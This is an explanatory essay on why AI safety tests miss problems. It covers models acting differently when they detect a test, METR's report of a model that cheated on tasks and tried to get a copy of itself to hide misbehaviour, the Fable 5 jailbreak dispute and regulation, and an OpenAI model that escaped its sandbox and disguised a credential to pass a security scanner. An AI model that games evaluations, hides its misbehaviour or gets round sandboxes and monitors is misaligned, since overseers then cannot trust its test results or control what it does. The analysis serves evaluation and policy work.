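Even a correctly configured and run test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves better than it would with real users. Evaluation awareness only requires the model to respond to some difference between test inputs and real ones, and it need not resemble human suspicion.

Most explanations for a missed problem apply to one test or one harm. OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test, for example, did not make its other test results less reliable. Evaluation awareness is more damaging because a model that behaves better whenever it detects a test can pass every test it detects. Some diesel cars passed emissions tests this way, using software that detected when they were being tested.

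Suppose the pharmacy chatbot Galen gives harmful answers to 2% of real dose questions. It recognises nine out of ten test questions as tests and answers all of those safely, so its harm rate in the test is 0.2%. The engineers would expect about two harmful answers in 1,000, which is within their limit of five.

### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising that it is being evaluated, saying so, and acting differently as a result. Evidence that a model does one of these is often poor evidence that it does the others.

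Models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. The real records came from public collections, so they may not resemble what a developer's own users send.

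The UK's AI Security Institute gave models the harder task of telling real material from a synthetic copy. Claude Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

Models also sometimes mention tests without being asked. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a clumsy test for political flattery, in which a simulated user kept stating a strong opinion and then switching to the opposite one. The model replied that people don't change their minds like this and that it thought the user was testing it. Across the institute's scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked it directly to tell tests from real use, it was not noticeably better than earlier models.

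Opus 5 was the best at spotting tests but mentioned testing in only 9.8% of the institute's main scenarios. The institute attributes this low rate mainly to its efforts to make the scenarios more realistic.

A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that internal activity in six open models distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which prompts would produce such a sign.

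Anthropic found an example in Opus 5 using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. While checking expenses, the model identified two rules that would count the same receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool's output was "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The model then reported the double-counted total without the note. The translation may be inaccurate. The example also does not show how common this is, because Anthropic found it in transcripts that its monitors had already flagged.

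Training can make models mention tests more often. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described an experimental training run in which the rate of such mentions reportedly rose from 2% to 20.6%. The increase alone doesn't show whether the model behaved differently.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

When Apollo tested Sonnet 4.5, it found that in at least some cases the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed awareness of being tested. A crude scenario might explain both the honesty and the awareness, since it makes the right choice obvious and also looks like a test. To find out whether awareness itself affects honesty, researchers have to change the model's awareness while keeping the scenario the same.

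Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on 100 scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong. In one, the model played a company's AI assistant that had shared trade secrets and could delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests in over 80% of its answers and did nothing wrong in any of the scenarios.

The researchers then identified 14 patterns of internal activity that seemed related to tests or fiction. They found one by comparing the model's activity on a sentence about a test with its activity on a sentence about an ordinary conversation. They reran the scenarios, suppressing one pattern at a time.

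Suppressing any of the patterns made the model mention tests less. With some patterns suppressed, it still did nothing wrong, but with most of the others it misbehaved in 1–5% of scenarios, and the highest rate was 8–9%. The model never misbehaved when the researchers suppressed ten patterns chosen at random, so the misbehaviour probably did not come from disrupting the model in general. In the scenario with the compliance scan, Sonnet 4.5 had originally refused to delete the files and had not mentioned a test. It deleted them when the researchers suppressed the pattern for testing, which suggests that it had refused partly because it was aware of the test, even though it had not said so.

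By the rule of three, no misbehaviour in 100 scenarios would suggest a rate below 3% in similar situations. The rates of up to 9% with the patterns suppressed suggest that the clean result depended partly on the model recognising the test. But they don't estimate how often it would misbehave in real use, because the highest rate came from the most effective of 14 patterns and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the suppression to get visible effects. Some of the patterns may also have been involved in the model's ethical reasoning.

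Anthropic points out that even the highest rate was below the older Sonnet 4's rate of roughly 11%, but with only 100 scenarios, the difference between 9% and 11% means very little. Its results on research sabotage are more convincing. In those tests, suppressing awareness of being tested raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In a test involving financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Sonnet 4.5 had probably improved, but the original tests exaggerated the improvement in some situations.

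Anthropic suggests that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, so the model need not have been trying to deceive anyone. Evaluators would still have a problem, because real situations may not provide the same reminder.

### Why the later evidence is mixed

In 2026, Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions but had little effect on other behaviour. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or asking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the same caution would protect real users. Mowshowitz thinks finding out which explanation is right should not be very difficult. In June, Anthropic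 reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, but that awareness of being tested had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

Researchers have also edited models' written reasoning, adding or removing statements about being in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting results. The work by Apollo and OpenAI found that these edits changed how often models acted covertly, but a later study of open models found small effects at most.

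A small effect from such edits doesn't show that awareness is harmless, because a model can still respond to a test when its written reasoning doesn't mention one. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams demonstrated this with models trained to add type hints, which are harmless labels in computer code, more often in tests than in real use. After they resampled the main model's reasoning until they detected no mention of a test, it still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests. The difference was 65 points in a smaller replication with another model. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that the behaviour is possible, but not that ordinary models do it.

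Awareness can also make a model look less safe than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model might misbehave in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences. The model's idea of what the test is for may matter too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B, an open model, complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated it as a test of its limits. An evaluator therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that every model is somewhat less safe than its score indicates.

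### Results that the evaluators did not trust

Evaluators have sometimes set aside good results because the model recognised the test. According to a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model had clearly recognised all three scenarios as tests, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model for a similar reason. These decisions are more credible than claims of test awareness made after a failure, because the evaluators had no failure to explain.

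An evaluator can also lose confidence in a measurement of a model's ability. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

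| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

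Cheating does not necessarily show evaluation awareness, because a model can exploit a badly designed task without recognising it as a test. However, METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment by GPT-5.6 Sol. It still concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says that this did not change its conclusions.

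### Can awareness excuse any failure?

Recognising a test is harmless if it doesn't change the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argued that awareness of being tested was not the main reason for that model's better results, because it had also improved in situations that could just as easily have come from real use. Anthropic found no significant difference between the model's behaviour in tests and in small pilot deployments. That is reassuring about everyday behaviour, but pilot users presumably give a model few opportunities for blackmail.

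The idea that a model may recognise a test without saying so can also make suspicion impossible to refute. Evaluators can treat misbehaviour as a sign that the model is unsafe, good behaviour that comes with a mention of the test as an act for their benefit, and good behaviour without such a mention as possible hidden awareness. METR's reasoning comes close to this. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected it, and said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less. METR had specific grounds for concern, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. But evaluators cannot learn anything from good behaviour unless they say what result would reduce their suspicion. METR thinks that checking whether models have learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to a company's internal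 systems.

A developer could excuse a missed problem by saying that the model recognised the test. This shifts the blame from the testers to the model, but the developer can't limit the explanation to the test that missed the problem. If the model behaved better because it recognised that test, the developer has to say which of its other passes came from tests that were just as recognisable.

Researchers can check whether test awareness explains a result. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that models' written reasoning responded differently to cues from a user and cues from a software tool. The researchers checked whether this was because the models more often suspected a test when the cue came from a user. Judges flagged awareness in only 2.7% of the user cases and 0.9% of the tool cases, and in several models the difference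 between responses to the two kinds of cue grew when the researchers excluded the flagged cases. Awareness stated in the reasoning therefore did not explain the difference, though unspoken awareness could still have contributed.

### How to check the explanation

Galen's engineers could take 1,000 real dose questions and write a tidy, exam-style version of each, with the same drug, patient and dose. If Galen gave 20 harmful answers to the real questions and two to the tidy ones, the exam style would have made it look safer. This wouldn't show that Galen had recognised a test, because misspellings and missing details can make a real question harder to answer.

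A third version would help separate the two explanations. The engineers could keep the customers' messy wording but add a note that the answer will be scored as part of a safety test. If Galen answered these questions much more safely than the same questions without the note, recognition would be the likely reason. If it did equally badly on both, the messy wording would be the more likely cause.

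The versions must differ only in how much they look like a test. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that models may have found its sabotage tests easy to spot partly because the stakes were higher than in the real material. Adding realistic details may not be enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that open models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, rather than on how realistic the scenario was. Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by using real conversations from an earlier model, as in deployment simulation.

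Matched prompts work best for common failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the engineers would need about 23,500 questions of each kind. For rarer harms, a developer with access to the model's internal activity can suppress signs that it recognises the test, as Anthropic did, and compare the effect with that of random changes to the same activity. Li and colleagues also recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is.

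If Galen answers all three versions equally safely, the engineers have little reason to think it passed by recognising the test. They should look instead for something in the customer's question that their own questions lacked.

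## What do governments do when a tested system proves unsafe after release?

A government may have to decide whether an AI system can stay on the market while the developer is explaining why its tests missed a problem, and often before anyone agrees how serious the problem is. The US government made such a decision in June 2026 about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew three days after its release.

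### What Anthropic claimed for Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and writing code that exploits them. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend important computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that flag requests about hacking. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead.

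In its launch announcement on 9 June, Anthropic described the safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". It was more cautious in the system card, where it called breaking them "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" and expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Its testers looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all hacking tasks at once, but also for ones that work on a single task.

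| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Public bug bounty (rewards for outsiders who break the safeguards), about 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, and two that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty, 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker, with up to 400 messages per task | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 |
| UK AI Security Institute | A jailbreak for single questions within a few hours, and partial success on longer tasks after about two more days |

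Anthropic acknowledged weaknesses in the bounties. Participants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself. Participants also could not automate their attacks through the programming interface, or rewind a conversation after a classifier had blocked it, as a real attacker might.

The British result was the most worrying. The institute got past the safeguards for single questions within hours. It attacked the final launch version and was still working on a stronger attack when Anthropic released the model. It cautioned that the time it took did not measure how robust the safeguards were, because it was adapting its methods to longer tasks. Even so, Anthropic launched Fable 5 knowing that the institute had got past the single-question safeguards, and it published that fact.

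### The bypass and the government's order

On 11 June, Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reportedly told the White House that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily.

On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order applied in the United States and abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

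According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, believed she was the only outside expert to have read the researchers' report. She wrote that the flaws were either already public or ones the researchers had planted.

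The Commerce Department's letter cited export laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Dawn reported the government's concern in its headline, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) quotes one who complained about the company's response to their concerns. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Another official told reporters that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

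Whether Anthropic was reckless depends partly on how dangerous the bypass was, and the officials could hardly have determined that in a day. They could fairly reply that this uncertainty was a reason to take the model down while they investigated. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the order was absurd, but he also thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked.

The government's earlier testing complicates its case. Anthropic said that US officials had helped test the safeguards before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. If so, the government had either missed the weakness or judged it acceptable. Other agencies also did not review the order before the government issued it. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told Congress that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

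### Was the bypass a failure of the safeguards?

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of leading models, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses.

This is an interpretive defence, since Anthropic denied that the event counted as a failure. It is better supported than most, because the company had distinguished universal jailbreaks from narrow ones in the system card and warned that some jailbreaks would succeed. But a customer who read only that the safeguards were robust enough for general release would not have learned how much the distinction mattered.

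Anthropic also tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. One vulnerability came with a demonstration of how to exploit it, and all eight models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

These comparisons are good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have extracted, because if the researchers used flaws that many models can find, the results cannot show whether Fable 5 would also have revealed flaws that only it can find. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, repeats a comparison made by critics of Anthropic, that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the escape is the worrying part.

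Mowshowitz does not think the bypass gave people a dangerous capability that weaker models lack, and he proposes an experiment to test this. Testers would take real software with a serious, unrepaired flaw that Mythos 5 had found but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Some people would try to exploit the flaw using Fable 5 and the reported technique, and others would try using the weaker models. Neither group would be told where the flaw was. If the people with Fable 5 did no better, the bypass gave them no useful advantage on that software. This would be a much better test than repeating Amazon's examples, though it would need enough pieces of software to make a chance result unlikely.

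The government had also tolerated a broader weakness in another model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Yet the United States had never used export controls to restrict an AI model before the Fable 5 order. This difference in treatment supports Anthropic's complaint about the standard, but the two models are not equally dangerous. On a 16-stage test of attacking a web browser's code, the model behind Fable 5 reached 10.75 on average with its safeguards off, and GPT-5.5 reached 4.44. A narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore matter more than a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, depending on what it lets users do.

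### The new filter and its cost

Anthropic and the government settled the dispute without agreeing on how serious the bypass had been. On 26 June, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

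The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, though Anthropic did not say by how much. The classifiers were already strict, because Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless to catch the harmful ones near the boundary. It calls this a safety margin. At launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and many users complained.

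A small increase in false alarms can affect many people because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose programmers send Fable 5 a million requests a day, and ten of them use the bypass. A filter that blocks 99% of bypass attempts stops about ten a day. If it also flags one more in every 200 harmless requests, about 5,000 harmless requests a day go to the weaker model, or roughly 500 for each attempt it stops. That could be justified if a single successful attempt might lead to a serious attack, but it isn't if the attempts produce only what people can freely get from other models.

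Anthropic's findings suggest that the filter has little benefit. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities, so a person repeating Amazon's examples gets much the same answer as before unless Opus 4.8 refuses. The filter makes a real difference only if the technique could have produced something more dangerous from Fable 5, which Anthropic had denied. The company may still have had good reasons to build the filter, since the government wanted the technique blocked and nobody had proved that it was harmless.

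Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic evidently could block the technique, but the rise in false alarms partly supports her warning about defenders. Anthropic says the safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment applies to the old safeguards, it is awkward for the department, which had suspended the model. But Anthropic needed CAISI's approval, and a published CAISI report would be better evidence than Anthropic's account.

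In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence for the model again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Those commitments included working with the government on safety procedures for future models.

### Does the severity scale clarify failure or redefine it?

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It did not name OpenAI as a partner, which Fortune (2026) took as a possible sign of distrust between the two rivals.

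The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what an attacker can already do with existing tools?
- On how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

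The total score determines the level. IT Brief New Zealand explains that this score is a minimum, so assessors can raise it if it seems to understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. But if a jailbreak scores zero on the first question, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how easy it is to use.

Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. If a jailbreak had made a model reveal the flaw in December 2021, when it became public, the jailbreak would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then. Every security scanner detects it today, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

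The scale does clarify some things. In June, the government and Anthropic argued over whether the bypass was a "jailbreak", which doesn't determine how dangerous it was. With a scale, they could have argued over how much it helped attackers, which they can test. Comparing a bypass with existing tools is also reasonable. CNAS, which doesn't sell AI models, includes a similar comparison in its proposal.

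A jailbreak's severity rating doesn't measure whether the safeguard worked. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot Galen has a filter meant to block advice on children's doses. A parent gets past it and is given the dose printed on the packet. Nobody gains dangerous information, so the bypass would score zero on a scale like Anthropic's. The filter has still failed, and the next question may be about a drug whose packet gives no dose for children. If the pharmacy chain records the bypass as merely informational, it may miss a useful warning.

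By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would probably be rated CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. That score may be right for the examples. But it should also reflect what the same technique could extract from harder targets, which the person reporting a jailbreak may not have tried. Otherwise, a serious weakness gets a low score when a cautious researcher stops after a harmless demonstration.

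Comparing jailbreaks with existing tools creates another problem as models improve. If two companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can cite the other's model as an existing tool, and both jailbreaks score zero for added risk. Each company is right that its own weakness adds little, but together they have made attacks easier than they were the year before. A regulator would need to measure that overall increase in risk separately.

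Anthropic wrote the draft after a dispute in which it had a lot at stake, and it plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to jailbreaks. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency do the scoring. The two agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants on models from several companies, and match the response to the risk, from a simple repair to cutting off public access. CNAS's scale also distinguishes jailbreaks that work only for a single answer from those that work through a long task in which the model acts by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for this, although it was the main limit on what the UK institute had achieved before the launch.

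The scale has already changed how Anthropic describes a passing test result. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but for Fable 5.1 it reported no evidence of "a critical severity jailbreak". Critical is the highest of the five levels, so the second statement would be true even if testers had found several jailbreaks at the level below. A system card that gave the number of jailbreaks found at every level, including CJS-0, would let readers judge how dangerous they were and how often the safeguards failed.

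### What the EU AI Act does with a system that passed

In the Fable 5 dispute, the government treated the model's danger and the company's behaviour as one question. The European Union's AI Act separates them, so an authority can find that a company broke the rules, that the technical standard it followed was inadequate, or that its system is dangerous even though it complies with the rules.

The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Under Article 40, a company can show compliance by following a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. An authority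 can still rebut this presumption by showing that the system breaks the law.

Suppose a company makes Scout, a program that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. A hypothetical standard requires the company to compare recommendation rates by sex and by age, and allows a difference of up to five percentage points. Scout recommends 30% of women and 31% of men, and the rates for different age groups are just as close. The Act lets makers of hiring systems assess their own compliance, so the company declares that Scout complies and puts it on the market.

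A supermarket chain uses Scout for a year. Scout marks down applicants with long gaps between jobs, many of whom had been seriously ill. It recommends 12% of these applicants for interview, compared with 30% of other applicants.

Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on how Scout performs in use. But if the company gathers only the figures on sex and age that the standard mentions, its monitoring will miss what its test missed. Rejected applicants can't see the pattern either, because each knows only her own result. In this example, a cancer charity notices the pattern after hearing similar stories from many patients and alerts the supermarket.

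The supermarket must tell the company about any serious incident it identifies, and Article 73 requires the company to report it to the national authority. Serious incidents include deaths and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discriminating against disabled workers. The company has at most 15 days to report after learning of the incident, or ten if someone has died. Until it has told the authority, it may not alter Scout in a way that could affect the investigation of causes, so it can't quietly repair the program and leave nobody able to check its explanation.

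Under Article 79, the authority then evaluates whether Scout complies with the Act. The company did everything in the standard, but the standard left out illness, and the Act also requires the company to check its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The authority can order the company to correct or withdraw Scout within 15 working days at most.

If the company misses the deadline, the authority can restrict or ban Scout in its country. It must then tell the Commission and the other member states why. One reason listed in Article 79 is a shortcoming in the harmonised standard itself. If the Commission agrees that the standard fell short, it can begin a procedure that may lead it to restrict or withdraw recognition of the standard. Other companies that relied on the standard would then lose the presumption for that part of their systems. Unlike the relevance defence,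 this makes one system's failure count against every system that passed in the same way.

The duty to name the cause applies only if Scout is banned, so if the company fixes Scout promptly, the standard may not be formally examined. A member state can object to a standard directly, but only if someone there realises that the standard was also at fault.

Article 82 covers a compliant system that still presents a risk. Suppose the company had checked for illness and removed the bias, and Scout now meets every requirement. All four large employers in a town use it. If four managers judged applications independently and each rejected 70%, about 24% of applicants would get four rejections. But if all four employers use Scout with the same settings, they all reject the same 70%, which no test at a single employer would have revealed.

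The authority could decide that shutting so many people out of work threatens their fundamental rights, although nobody has broken the Act. After consulting the public body that protects those rights, it can require the company to remove the risk. It can do this without proving that Scout's tests were unsound or getting the company to admit it. The Commission then reviews whether the measure is justified.

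Companies can reasonably complain that the rules are less predictable when a company can do everything the law requires and still receive an order. But without such orders, a dangerous system would stay in use until legislators rewrote the requirements. EU product law gives companies some protection by requiring an authority to state the exact grounds for its decision and, normally, to hear the company first. Anthropic received neither protection in full when the Commerce Department sent its letter.

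A hiring system cannot yet go through these steps as a high-risk system. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU's high-risk duties for hiring systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market at the relevant date is mostly exempt until its maker significantly changes its design. If Scout's maker released the biased version in November 2027 and did not change its design, the authority would have to rely on older laws against discrimination.

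### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

A general-purpose model such as Fable 5 falls under a different part of the Act from hiring systems and medical devices. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Until harmonised standards exist for such models, developers can use an official code of practice to show that they comply.

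The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model's code if necessary. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about a risk across the EU, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

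If another jailbreak like Amazon's came to light, the Commission could run Mowshowitz's experiment or pay someone to run it. It would then have its own evidence of what the bypass allowed, so it would not have to choose between the developer's account and a rival's. But a proper evaluation might take weeks, and the American officials wanted the model offline within hours. The Commission's powers are too new for anyone to tell from past cases how it would act under that kind of time pressure.

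### Reports and promises in the United States

American states have focused on requiring developers to disclose serious incidents. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has given developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours.

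California's definition of a critical incident is narrow. It covers, for example, harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if the deception substantially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Most of the failures in the earlier sections would probably not qualify. GPT-4o's flattery caused no single disaster, and a death like Adam Raine's would not count merely because a chatbot had contributed to it. The Amazon bypass would not have qualified either, since by Anthropic's account it led to no harm.

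A narrow definition keeps the office from being overwhelmed by reports of bad answers, but the state will learn little about frequent, smaller failures. Those failures could show that an evaluation method is unreliable long before a catastrophe occurs. A developer could report them in bulk, perhaps in a yearly table comparing what each test predicted with what happened in use.

Illinois will add audits from 2028. Their value will depend on whether auditors can examine the test questions, the logs and the reports of failures in use, as well as a company's safety policy. With the policy alone, an auditor can confirm that the company followed its own procedure, as the makers of Scout did, but cannot judge whether the procedure tested the right things.

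Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and set up a board committee. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor might find a weakness like the one in Fable 5 before a competitor does, but could not make a company withdraw the model. After its own suspension, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law. The accord does not create such a process. It also does not settle whether laws on exporting sensitive technology allow the government to decide who may use an AI model, a legal question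 that Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) raised in June.

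## Do revised tests catch the next problem?

Developers and governments usually respond to a missed problem by revising a test or a rule. A revised test will probably catch the same problem if it comes back, because the test's designers knew about it. It is harder to establish whether the test will catch a different problem.

### A model that would not give up

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods. During a limited, monitored internal trial, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

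OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives two main examples. In one, OpenAI asked the model to find a faster way to train a small language model and to report its results only on an internal channel. The task's public instructions said to post results on a public website, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but others had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

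In the other example, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A security scanner blocked it, so the model disguised its access credential to get past the scanner. The model told the user what it was doing.

Earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of a sandbox, so OpenAI's evaluations may have been adequate until the company trained a model to persist. Many of the usual safety controls also check one action at a time, so they can miss a long series of acceptable actions that adds up to something nobody would have approved.

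### What OpenAI repaired, and how it checked

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes before restoring limited access. It used the incidents to build new tests, which it calls incident-derived evaluations. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because it had found that its models got worse at this as a task went on. It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work and can pause it. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

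OpenAI says that improving a model's results on the tests derived from incidents led to safer behaviour in use, but it gave no figures. It also made several changes at the same time, so even a large improvement would not show how much the new tests contributed.

To check the monitor, OpenAI took a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is a sensible way to test a monitor, but OpenAI did not say how many situations it used or what share of the misbehaviour the monitor caught. Its severity judgement also seems generous. In one missed case, the model tried without a good reason to get into other employees' computers. In another, the model issued a command that could have shut down every process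 the model was allowed to stop, and the command failed only because it timed out.

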